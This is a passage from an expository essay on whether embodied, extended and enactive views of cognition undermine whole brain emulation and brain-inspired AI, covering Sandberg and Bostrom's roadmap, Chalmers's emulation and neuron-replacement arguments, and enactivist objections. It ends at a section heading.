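# Embodied and extended cognition as objections to brain emulation and brain-inspired artificial intelligence

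## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which thinking depends on the rest of the body as well as the brain. Extended cognition, a related view, adds that tools and surroundings can be parts of a mind. Both arose in opposition to the older view that the brain does all the thinking and does it by computing. Some people hope to build a mind through whole brain emulation, which copies a particular brain in software, or through brain-inspired AI, which borrows structures or principles from brains without copying any particular one. The objection drawn from these views is that either project could succeed as engineering and still not produce a human-like mind.

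### Copying a brain and borrowing from brains

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a plan for copying a brain. Technicians scan the brain in fine detail, software turns the scan into a model of the brain's parts, and a computer runs the model. If the model is faithful enough, it should behave essentially like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that this requires only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, without an understanding of how the whole brain produces thought.

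Brain emulation is at an early stage. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), complete connectomes (maps of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections) exist only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. For the roundworm, researchers have built closed-loop models, which move a simulated body and receive the results of that movement as input. For mice and humans there are only proofs of concept.

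Brain-inspired AI has a longer history than emulation. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed networks of simple logic gates as idealized models of neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the artificial neural networks that came later. Each node has a numerical activation, which it passes along weighted connections, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. These networks are inspired by neurophysiology, but their nodes don't correspond to individual neurons in a real brain. The two approaches may eventually converge. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation expect it to lead to AI systems whose architecture mirrors ours, which might make it easier to align their behaviour with human values.

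Much of the argument depends on the difference between "simulation" and "emulation", though people often use the words interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current inputs I to the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rules F and G *simulates* the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It *emulates* the system only if F is also the same rule as f once we match the states of the two systems one for one. An emulation therefore reproduces how the system's internal state changes as well as its outputs.

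A model of a chaotic system can't strictly meet this standard, because tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original behave differently. Even three neurons can form such a system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of you could then come to act differently from you, as long as it did something you might have done.

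Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and tie it to a chosen level of biophysical detail, such as whole neurons or the molecules inside them. They illustrate it with a large language model, a neural network that learns statistical patterns from text, trained on one person's diary. The model might convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but it would probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the same kind of trace that the diarist's brain holds, or report that there was none.

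Complaints about mere imitation therefore apply to the diary model but not automatically to an emulation. A critic of emulation has to make the stronger claim that even a copy with the right inner workings would lack something. Brain-inspired AI fits neither description neatly, since it has no particular brain to match.

### Why a copy might have a mind at all

The usual reason for expecting software to have a mind is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not the material that plays it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which can be made of almost anything as long as they catch mice. *Functionalism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Suppose pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong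 with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Then any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whether the state consists of nerve activity or of something in silicon.

Philosophers call this last possibility multiple realizability: different physical things can realize the same kind of mental state. Memory looks like an actual case. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, points out that human memory depends on the hippocampus and bee memory on quite different structures called mushroom bodies, and that implanted chips might one day do the same job. He also records growing doubt about how common multiple realizability is. In one famous experiment, researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could still see, but much worse than ordinary ferrets, and the rerouted tissue had developed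 some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so this is a poor example of the same capacity in a different kind of structure. The experiment does not show that silicon could not realize a mind, but it is a reason not to treat multiple realizability as already proved by biology.

Computationalism is the separate view that mental processes are computations. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes it as a cluster of positions. In the classical version, thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, and the symbols combine much as words do. In the connectionist version, thinking is activity spreading through a network of simple units whose connections change with learning. Computationalists mean the claim literally, but they need not think that the brain resembles a laptop. Most of them do not claim that the brain is a programmable, general-purpose machine, so evidence that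 it is not one does not refute their view.

People often hold functionalism and computationalism together, but neither entails the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that mental processes are computations, and pointed out that someone who thinks so need not also define beliefs by their functional roles. A functionalist could hold that functional roles make states mental but doubt that computation fills those roles.

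### Four ways of looking beyond the brain

The opposition is called 4E cognition, for embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. Newen and Gallagher (2026) briefly define each term in *4E Cognition*.

*Embodied* cognition comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, high-level thought uses the brain's systems for sensing and moving. Hearing the verb "kick", for example, is accompanied by activity in the brain area for the foot. A good copy of the brain would include all of this, since it happens inside the skull. In the strong form, bodily features and processes outside the brain, such as posture, movement and gut activity, are part of the thinking itself. Newen and Gallagher give the position of the eyes as one example. Human eyes face forward and their fields overlap widely, which gives good depth perception, while a horse's eyes sit at the sides of its head and take in nearly everything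 around it, with much less overlap.

*Embedded* cognition is the claim that thinking depends causally on the thinker's surroundings. For example, someone who has shelved their books alphabetically can find a title with less mental effort. *Extended* cognition is the further claim that some of these outside resources are parts of the mind, as in the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease whose notebook serves as his memory.

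*Enacted* cognition consists at least partly of an agent's abilities to act. On this account, perceiving a table involves knowing how its appearance will change as one walks round it. Many who call themselves enactivists mean more than that. Evan Thompson (2018), in *Evolving Enactivism*, a review of the book of that name, bases the approach on two claims: that interaction between an agent and its environment is part of cognition, and that living beings generate and maintain themselves (at the level of the single cell, biologists call this autopoiesis). In this report, "the enactive view" means this fuller position, on which a mind is the activity of a self-maintaining organism dealing with its surroundings.

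The embedded and extended views differ only over the kind of dependence involved. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference with a car. Fuel has a causal role. The car will not run without it, but a car with an empty tank is still a car. The motor has a constitutive role, since having one is part of what it is to be a car. Everyone agrees that bodies and surroundings influence thought, as the oxygen in the air does. The controversial claim is that their role is constitutive, like the motor's.

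A car needs a motor, but an electric one will do as well as a petrol one. Similarly, a body could be a real part of the mind, and an artificial body might still serve. Showing that a mind constitutively depends on a body shows that a copy must contain something in the body's place, but leaves open whether it has to be flesh.

### Two claims that are easy to run together

The opening summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* ends with the sentence "The brain is not a computer, or not the seat of cognition." This sentence contains two claims, one about process (brains do not work like computers) and one about location (minds are not only in brains). According to Gallagher, in *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, most embodied views reject the idea that the mind is confined to the brain, the idea that it computes, or both, and some reject neither.

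Minds could extend beyond brains and still be entirely computational. The philosopher Robert Wilson considers someone who multiplies two large numbers with pencil and paper. If the multiplication is a computation, Wilson argues, some of its steps take place on the paper, so the computation runs partly outside the head. Andy Clark, the best-known defender of extended minds, relies on the similar idea that a notebook can play the same functional role as brain tissue. Both arguments depend on functionalism or computationalism.

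Conversely, minds could be located entirely in brains that do not compute. The psychophysical identity thesis, an older rival of functionalism, holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state, as water is H2O. Someone who accepts it can hold that the whole mind is inside the skull and that what neurons do there is biology, not computation. They would deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, but would still expect a chip to have no mental states.

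The two claims call for different remedies. If only the claim about location is true, the engineers have drawn the model's boundary too narrowly and can try to widen it, but if only the claim about process is true, widening it won't help. Sandberg and Bostrom also separate the two issues when they list their project's assumptions. One is "brain-centeredness", that accurate behaviour requires modelling only the brain and some parts of the body. Another is "computability", that a computer could in principle calculate whatever in the brain's activity makes a difference to behaviour.

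Computability, the assumption that a computer could simulate the brain, is weaker than computationalism, the assumption that the brain works like a computer. Forecasters simulate storms on computers even though storms are not computers, and a computer might reproduce a brain's behaviour even if the brain works quite differently. Critics reply that a simulated storm does not make anything wet, and that simulated thinking may be no closer to real thinking. This comparison supports them only if thinking is like rain rather than arithmetic, because a simulated sum still gives a real answer.

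### What exactly the machine is supposed to lack

A critic may deny the machine any of three things. *Intelligent performance* is what it can do, such as solving problems, learning, and holding down a job. *Human-like mental states* are beliefs, memories, fears and other states of the kinds that people have. *Consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be the machine. Some of these can exist without the others. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and a bat may well be conscious while having few mental states that we would recognize.

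The same distinction separates artificial general intelligence (AGI) from strong AI. AGI is a machine that can perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, whatever goes on inside it. Strong AI is the philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, not merely act as if it had one. Evidence that AGI is possible therefore does not settle whether strong AI is true.

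Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success cover similar ground. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, and an "individual" emulation keeps most of one person's memories and skills. Above these come an emulation that could fill a human job and then a "mind emulation", which has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom say only the mind emulation has to assume multiple realizability. They mainly examine the levels below these last two, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report altogether. David Chalmers's emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and so a good copy of it would be intelligent, also concerns performance. A critic who denies that an emulation would be conscious may therefore not be contradicting anything its engineers have promised.

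Newen and Gallagher ask whether Sophia, a humanoid robot, could be afraid of an aggressive dog, on a theory that treats an emotion as a pattern of seven kinds of feature. Engineers could give Sophia four of them: a disposition to flee or freeze, a frightened face, the judgement that the dog is dangerous, and a focus on that dog. Sophia would still lack bodily arousal and felt fear, and the remaining feature, the way company and social norms shape human fear, is hard to apply to a robot. Newen and Gallagher suggest that if four features are enough, Sophia would have a new, nonconscious type of fear. On their account, the robot performs well but isn't conscious, and whether it has mental states depends on how similar to ours a state must be to count as mental.

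Given these distinctions, we can state the objection as an argument about X, where X is intelligent performance, human-like mental states, or consciousness.

1. A human mind depends on more than the brain: on the rest of the living body, and perhaps on tools and surroundings.
2. What brains do to produce a mind is not, or not only, computation.
3. Something that premise 1 or premise 2 identifies is necessary for X, and no computational or artificial substitute could do its work.
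4. A whole brain emulation, or an AI built on the brain's pattern, would lack that thing or have only a substitute for it.
5. Therefore such a machine would lack X.

The argument needs only one of premises 1 and 2, so refuting either computationalism's critics or the extended mind thesis alone does not defeat it. Premise 1 is modest on its own, and hardly anyone denies its causal form. Most of the argument's strength has to come from premise 3, which is also the premise most affected by the choice of X. If X is intelligent performance, a single capable machine without the supposedly necessary ingredient would refute premise 3, but if X is consciousness, there is no agreed test that could refute it.

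Premise 4 is not true by definition either. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan already includes a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment, and Zanichelli and colleagues count embodiment among the core capabilities the field requires, including the hormones that carry signals between body and brain. A critic of an emulation that models the body has to explain why a modelled body is not good enough, and for that they need premise 3.

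## The case that copying the brain is enough

The simplest argument for brain emulation is that if the brain is a physical mechanism, a good enough copy should do what the brain does, even if nobody understands how the brain works or has a theory of what a mind is. To argue that the copy would also be conscious, supporters add a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time.

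### The emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the argument to support a prediction about AI, by which he means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. It runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. Emulating it will produce AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as wars, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

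Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The other organs of the body appear to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. He also claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that anyone who simulates a machine's microphysical processes closely enough has emulated the machine. He concludes that people will be able to emulate the brain.

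Because of these claims, the argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Someone who simulated every atom of a pocket calculator would get correct sums without knowing how the circuits add. Sandberg and Bostrom give a similar example from the brain. If neurons bind concepts together in thought by firing in rhythm, a correct model of the neurons will also fire in rhythm, even if its builders know nothing about binding. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that emulation needs some understanding in practice, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

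The remaining premise, that emulating the brain will produce AI, is close to true by definition. Chalmers uses "emulation" more loosely than the 2008 roadmap's formal definition, to mean any simulation of internal processes detailed enough to reproduce a system's approximate patterns of behaviour. He also stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, and he counts any physical output as behaviour. Under these definitions, a machine that reproduces an average person's behaviour is as intelligent as that person, even if it has no experiences. Chalmers can therefore set aside the objection from John Searle and Ned Block that an emulated brain might have no mind. He thinks they are wrong, but points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

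Other critics deny that a computer could emulate the brain at all. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human thought relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers replies that such a brain would still be a mechanism, so engineers could build an artificial device that used the same processes. This reply defends the prediction that there will be AI, but not the plan to copy a brain in ordinary software. Sandberg and Bostrom think Penrose is very unlikely to be right, but if he were, they would need a quantum computer and a new way of scanning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. This objection is weaker, since artificial neural networks do not work that way either.

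### How much detail a copy needs

A molecule-by-molecule simulation may be possible in principle, but nobody could run one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
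| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | 10⁴³ |

In May 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is far too slow to simulate a brain atom by atom. Brain emulation therefore depends on finding a coarser level that will do. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the assumption that, at some level between single atoms and the whole brain, the large-scale activity is no longer sensitive to the details below. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following its individual atoms, for example, but they cannot predict a turbulent flow at the large scale without simulating the small scale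 too.

In 2008 nobody knew whether the brain has a cut-off, a scale below which an emulation can replace the details with simpler rules. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no cut-off exists. One plausible cut-off is the synapse, where a simple rule for how strongly a signal passes might stand in for the chemistry. But stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's perceptual decisions, so small disturbances sometimes matter a great deal. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most chose a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome (the cell's small molecules). These were educated guesses, and the range covers a ten-million-fold difference in computing power.

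Emulation at the chosen level also assumes that scientists understand the components well enough to model them accurately, and that a computer someone could build can run the model. Work on single neurons gives some grounds for optimism about both. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a nerve cell's membrane, take about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised a simplified model that takes 13. By his own count, it reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing, against 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. But the simpler model ignores the biophysics, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that such shortcuts will work only if the biophysics doesn't affect the network, for instance through the exact timing of spikes.

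### The body in the 2008 roadmap

The assumption of brain-centeredness leaves out parts of the body, but *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* does not propose running a brain by itself. Its complete system links three models. The brain model sends motor signals to a body model, which turns them into muscle contractions. An environment model calculates the effects of the movements and returns light, sound and contact to the body model, whose simulated senses convert them into nerve signals for the brain model. A robot could replace the virtual body.

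Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could function for a short time with very little embodiment or communication. They consider both important for long-term function, especially in a human emulation, and cite 1960s research in which people deprived of sensation or movement began to think and perceive less well within days.

The spinal cord shows that the line between brain and body can shift. Its neurons learn, and its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible, though neuroscientists once regarded it as little more than a cable with some reflexes. An emulation without the original cord would lose some of the bodily control the person had learned. A generic cord might do instead, but the emulated person could then spend months of subjective time relearning how to move a virtually paralysed body. Including the original cord would add little to the size of the emulation, since it has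 about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain.

The body also surrounds the brain with chemicals, including hormones, nutrients, salts, dissolved gases and perhaps immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom judge it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need a model of these. The model would have to cover perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules, but most of their concentrations change over seconds or longer, so simulating them would take little computation compared with simulating neurons, which signal over milliseconds. Even simple models of blood oxygen, nutrients and hormones might be enough to let exertion affect the brain and make an emulation hungry.

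How realistic the simulated body and environment must be depends on the aim. An "adequate" body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, while a "convincing" one feels nearly or wholly like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate, based on a published simulation of 30 arm muscles, that simulating a body with all 600 or so muscles would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. A convincing environment for all the senses would take several times that, which is still far less than the brain model would need. They suggest testing a body model by connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled.

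These figures suggest that computing power for the body will not be the bottleneck, but they do not show that the roadmap gives the body the right role. In the roadmap's design, the body affects the mind only through the signals and substances that reach the brain. This is a causal role, like that of fuel in a car, and the stronger embodied views hold that the body does more.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

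None of this shows that an emulation would be conscious. The best-known argument that it would be is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and inputs and lead to outputs, but not what the components are made of.

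Chalmers begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon duplicate of you, called Robot, could have your functional organization but no experience. We can get from you to Robot in small steps. First a chip replaces a single neuron. Converters translate the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital form and translate its results back, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before. Next a chip replaces an adjacent neuron, and a direct digital link connects the two chips. The process continues until no neurons remain. Since each chip does exactly what its neuron did, your behaviour never changes. Suppose you start out at a noisy basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. By hypothesis Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing, so you must have lost your experience somewhere along the way.

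If consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron with a chip would blank out a whole field of vivid experience, and an experimenter could turn your consciousness on and off by switching between the two. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the fundamental laws we know contain no such jumps, and any point for the jump would be arbitrary.

Alternatively, your experience might have faded. Joe, halfway along the series, would then see a tepid pink where you saw bright red, and hear a distant rumble instead of a roar. Yet he would tell everyone how vivid the uniforms are, complain about the noise, and by any functional standard believe what he says. Some patients who have gone blind do insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's works as well as yours. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that a rational, attentive person is not so badly wrong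 about their own experience. He therefore thinks Joe's experience probably never faded. If experience never fades or vanishes along the series, Robot is conscious too.

In Searle's version, you might realize with horror that you were going blind while hearing your own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the system could be the physical basis of this new, horrified belief. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when you were enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

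So far the argument allows the copy's experience to differ in kind from the original's, with blue in place of red, for example. To exclude this, Chalmers imagines giving part of your brain a silicon backup and a switch between the two circuits. If silicon gave you blue where neurons gave you red, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colours you experienced, yet you would notice nothing. He finds that even harder to accept than the case of Joe. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from the 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) concludes that consciousness would carry over into a good enough simulation, although the wetness of a storm would not.

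Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on any particular material, but offers a way to resist it. Suppose an experience is a brain-wide pattern of activity in neural tissue, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. Replacing neurons preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the pattern counts as *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. On this account, experience neither fades nor stops at a sharp point, and Robot can still lack it.

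This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, though it is hard to picture a state that is neither definitely felt nor definitely unfelt. It also assumes that conscious brain activity forms a single whole, which some neuroscientists dispute. Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. Still, the reply is coherent, and Chalmers claims only to have shown that denying consciousness to a functional duplicate has implausible consequences. His principle also covers only functional duplicates, so it would not apply to silicon if only living cells could duplicate what neurons do.

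The thought experiment also depends on where the replaced system ends. Any functional organization has a boundary, because its definition separates the system's components from its inputs and outputs. Chalmers draws the boundary around the brain. He replaces the neurons, and the supporting glial cells if they turn out to matter, but keeps the system connected to a body throughout. If the argument works, the creature at the end of the series is conscious, with a silicon brain in what may still be an ordinary human body.

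An upload has also lost its original body. Chalmers gives it artificial eyes, ears and limbs, in a physical or virtual environment. The neuron-by-neuron series does not cover this change, though a supporter of emulation could extend the series to the body, replacing it piece by piece. The extension works only if each new part preserves the functional organization of the old one. An "adequate" body would not do this, because it is deliberately simpler than a real one. Supporters then have to say that whatever the simpler body leaves out was never part of the conscious system and only supplied it with inputs. The thought experiment relies on this assumption without supporting it.

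### The brain as proof and as yardstick

The case for brain-inspired AI needs much weaker assumptions than the case for brain emulation. People are physical and intelligent, so some arrangements of matter are intelligent, and no law of nature rules out building another. Chalmers makes the related argument that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same, and much faster. They need not copy any particular brain, and may do better not to. Making an emulation of an average person more accurate would not raise its intelligence above average, whereas engineers can keep improving a learning algorithm.

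Research on emulation could help develop brain-inspired AI. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if scientists could efficiently simulate the small circuits of the cortex and their learning rules, the result might serve as a general learning system. Its design would come from the brain, but it would not have any particular person's memories.

The brain may show roughly how much computing power intelligence takes. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do similar visual processing, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reasoned from the energy available for nerve signals and got about 2 × 10¹⁵. These figures from the 1980s and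 1990s agree fairly well, but they all rest on the assumption that the brain computes through neurons signalling to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom also list an estimate of 10²⁸, which counts the protein tubes inside cells as computing elements.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. His 10¹⁵ figure is a thousand times lower than the roadmap's estimate for even a spiking network, because a machine can match the brain's performance without reproducing its mechanism. Such estimates mattered most when forecasters had no highly capable AI systems to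 measure directly, and are now largely of historical interest.

### Where an embodied critic would disagree

An embodied critic can accept that the brain is a machine, and even that people will one day emulate it, but still dispute the premise that emulating it will produce AI. A brain's outputs are nerve impulses, which become behaviour only when a body carries them out. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, denies that intelligence could arise in a closed system, because intelligence is rooted in rich, rapid exchange with the world through the senses and movement. The roadmap's design is not closed, however, so to object to it the critic must also reject brain-centeredness, by arguing that the modelled parts of the body are too few or too crude.

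Engineers could respond by modelling more of the body. Chalmers's reason for calling the brain a machine also applies to the heart, the gut and the skin, so a supporter can extend the emulation argument to the whole organism, or to the organism and its surroundings. A critic who still denies that the result would behave intelligently must then show that this larger system has a part no computer could simulate.

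Critics concerned with consciousness or human-like mental states can also reject the premise that functional organization is enough. Defenders of the enactive view reject it if they hold that a mind requires a body that actually maintains itself, not just a model of one. Defenders of the extended mind usually accept the premise but dispute where the mind's boundary lies, and would include Otto's notebook among its components.

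A similar objection applies to the existence proof. Evolution produced intelligent people, who have bodies and grow up among other people, so their intelligence does not prove that a brain's organization would be enough without a body and other people. The yardstick also measures only the brain, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticizes the assumption behind it, that intelligence is entirely in the brain.

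## The case that a mind needs a living body

In Chalmers's silicon-chip argument, the body's role is to supply the brain with inputs. Defenders of the enactive view reject this division between brain and body. They hold that a mind is the activity of a whole living organism, and their argument begins with creatures that have no brain.

### Why things matter to a bacterium

The word "enactive" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. According to Gefter's *Enaction for QBists* (2024), they rejected three assumptions of mainstream cognitive science: that we live in a world with ready-made properties, that we learn about those properties by representing them internally, and that a separate self does the representing. They proposed instead that cognition is "embodied action", through which an organism and the world it deals with take shape together.

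The biological theory behind this is autopoiesis, or self-production. Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana introduced the term in the 1970s for the minimal organization of a living thing. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use a definition from Varela's later work. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continually regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism from drifting away. A car factory is not autopoietic, because the components it produces are not the ones it consists of.

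Thompson developed the view at length in *Mind in Life* (2007). Thompson and Stapleton give a shorter version in *Making Sense of Sense-Making* (2008), arguing that minds require autonomy, of which autopoiesis is the chemical version. The processes in an autonomous system depend on one another, form a unit, and determine how the system can interact with the world. The system is also precarious, meaning that the separate processes would run down without the network. A nervous system or an insect colony might qualify, although neither builds a membrane around itself.

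Thompson and Stapleton illustrate the link to minds with bacteria that feed on sugar. The cells tumble about until they happen to point towards more sugar, and then they swim that way. Sugar is food for the bacterium because of how the bacterium's metabolism keeps the cell going, not because of anything in the sugar molecule itself. Thompson and Stapleton call this behaviour "sense-making", meaning that the organism deals with its surroundings in terms of what is good or bad for its own continuation. On the enactive view, all cognition, including ours, is sense-making of this kind.

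Self-production alone would not be enough for sense-making, because it supplies only one standard, survival, which a system either meets or fails. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore adds the requirement of adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect when changes in its state are moving it towards the limits of what it can survive, and can act to reverse them in time. Conditions can then be better or worse for the system, as they are for an animal that is tired or ill but not dying.

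The argument connecting meaning with self-maintenance comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A machine exists whether it is running or not, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". Jonas thinks an organism has something to be concerned about because it can fail at this, and that a thing that would continue to exist whatever it did would have nothing at stake.

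The weak point is the step from having needs to having concerns. A tree needs water, but few people would say it minds going without. Froese and Ziemke admit in a note that precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful perspective, and that it does not explain why there is something it is like to be an organism. They suggest judging the idea by how coherent the resulting theory is. The theory explains, without mentioning a designer or an observer, why sugar is good for a bacterium, but it does not show that self-maintenance is the only way for a system to acquire a point of view.

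### Why a robot body would not be enough

Froese and Ziemke think that putting an AI in a robot can provide a loop between sensing and moving, but that this loop is only one of the things that meaning requires. Researchers have taken bodies seriously in AI since the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots that respond directly to their surroundings. Froese and Ziemke regard this as progress because a robot that acts and then senses the results can get information directly from the world, so it doesn't need an internal model that quickly goes out of date.

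A thermostat also has a loop of this kind, but its goal is the goal of whoever set it. Froese and Ziemke argue that adding drives to a robot does not help. Domenico Parisi describes a robot with two extra inputs that encode hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke argue that only an outside observer gives them the meaning "hunger" or "thirst".

Froese and Ziemke make the same point about a robot on a table. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed that a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy some condition for its viability. A robot could then qualify by moving about on a table top without stopping or falling off. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary condition, that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. Under the proposed definition, the robot would stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although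 crossing matters only to the experimenter.

An organism's limits are different because they follow from how it keeps itself in existence. Froese and Ziemke therefore propose a design principle for "enactive AI": a system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. A robot that remains the same robot whether it is switched on or off does not do this. Froese and Ziemke doubt that anyone could build a robot with a full metabolism, but they leave open whether the principle requires one. Gefter puts the objection more bluntly: "A robot doesn't have a body. A robot is an object." Yet Gefter leaves the door to AI "open just a crack", because enactivists recognize several levels of body, such as the organic, the sensorimotor and the linguistic, each with its own kind of self-production.

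Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that the missing ingredient may be irrelevant to engineers. They deny that the robot has goals of its own or a perspective from which anything matters, so their argument is about human-like mental states and consciousness, and better performance by later robots would not answer it. Gefter goes further and rules out "general intelligence" for any machine without autopoiesis, but this follows only if intelligence is defined as sense-making. The argument does not identify any task that such a machine would be unable to do.

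### Perceiving as something we do

The philosopher Alva Noë also concludes that minds need bodies, but he starts from perception. In *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World* (2008), he compares consciousness to dancing, which requires many things to happen inside the dancer but consists in moving with the music and a partner. In his *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he describes a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered space and perceiving it bit by bit through skilled movement. Noë thinks seeing also works this way, drawing on practical knowledge of how our movements change what reaches our senses.

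Some of Noë's evidence comes from goggles that swap left and right. He reports that wearers describe boundaries between objects breaking up, strange bulges, and seemingly random movement, rather than an ordinary scene reversed. He thinks this happens because turning the eyes no longer has its usual effects. Wearers who keep the goggles on long enough learn the new effects and see clearly again.

He also relies on experiments in which blind people wear a camera that drives a grid of small stimulators on their back or tongue. At first they feel only touches. After they practise moving the camera themselves, the sensations become something like sight, and they duck when someone throws a ball at their head.

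Noë infers that a creature needs a body like ours to perceive as we do. Ned Block objects that this confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. We may need bodies to acquire our perceptual skills, and we may have to move to bring an experience about, but the experience could still depend only on the resulting pattern of brain activity. Block holds that if the same pattern came about in some other way, the experience would occur too. *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark 2009) applies this criticism to the camera experiments. The experiments show that active movement trains the brain, but they don't settle whether movement is part of the experience once the training is over.

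Block and Clark interpret these experiments correctly. An emulation made from an adult's brain would keep what that brain had learned from years of moving and looking, so Noë's evidence gives no reason to expect it to be blind. The goggle experiments do suggest a practical problem, because an emulated person whose simulated body responded to the brain's commands in unfamiliar ways might see similar bulges and dissolving edges until they adapted.

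### Turning the vat into a body

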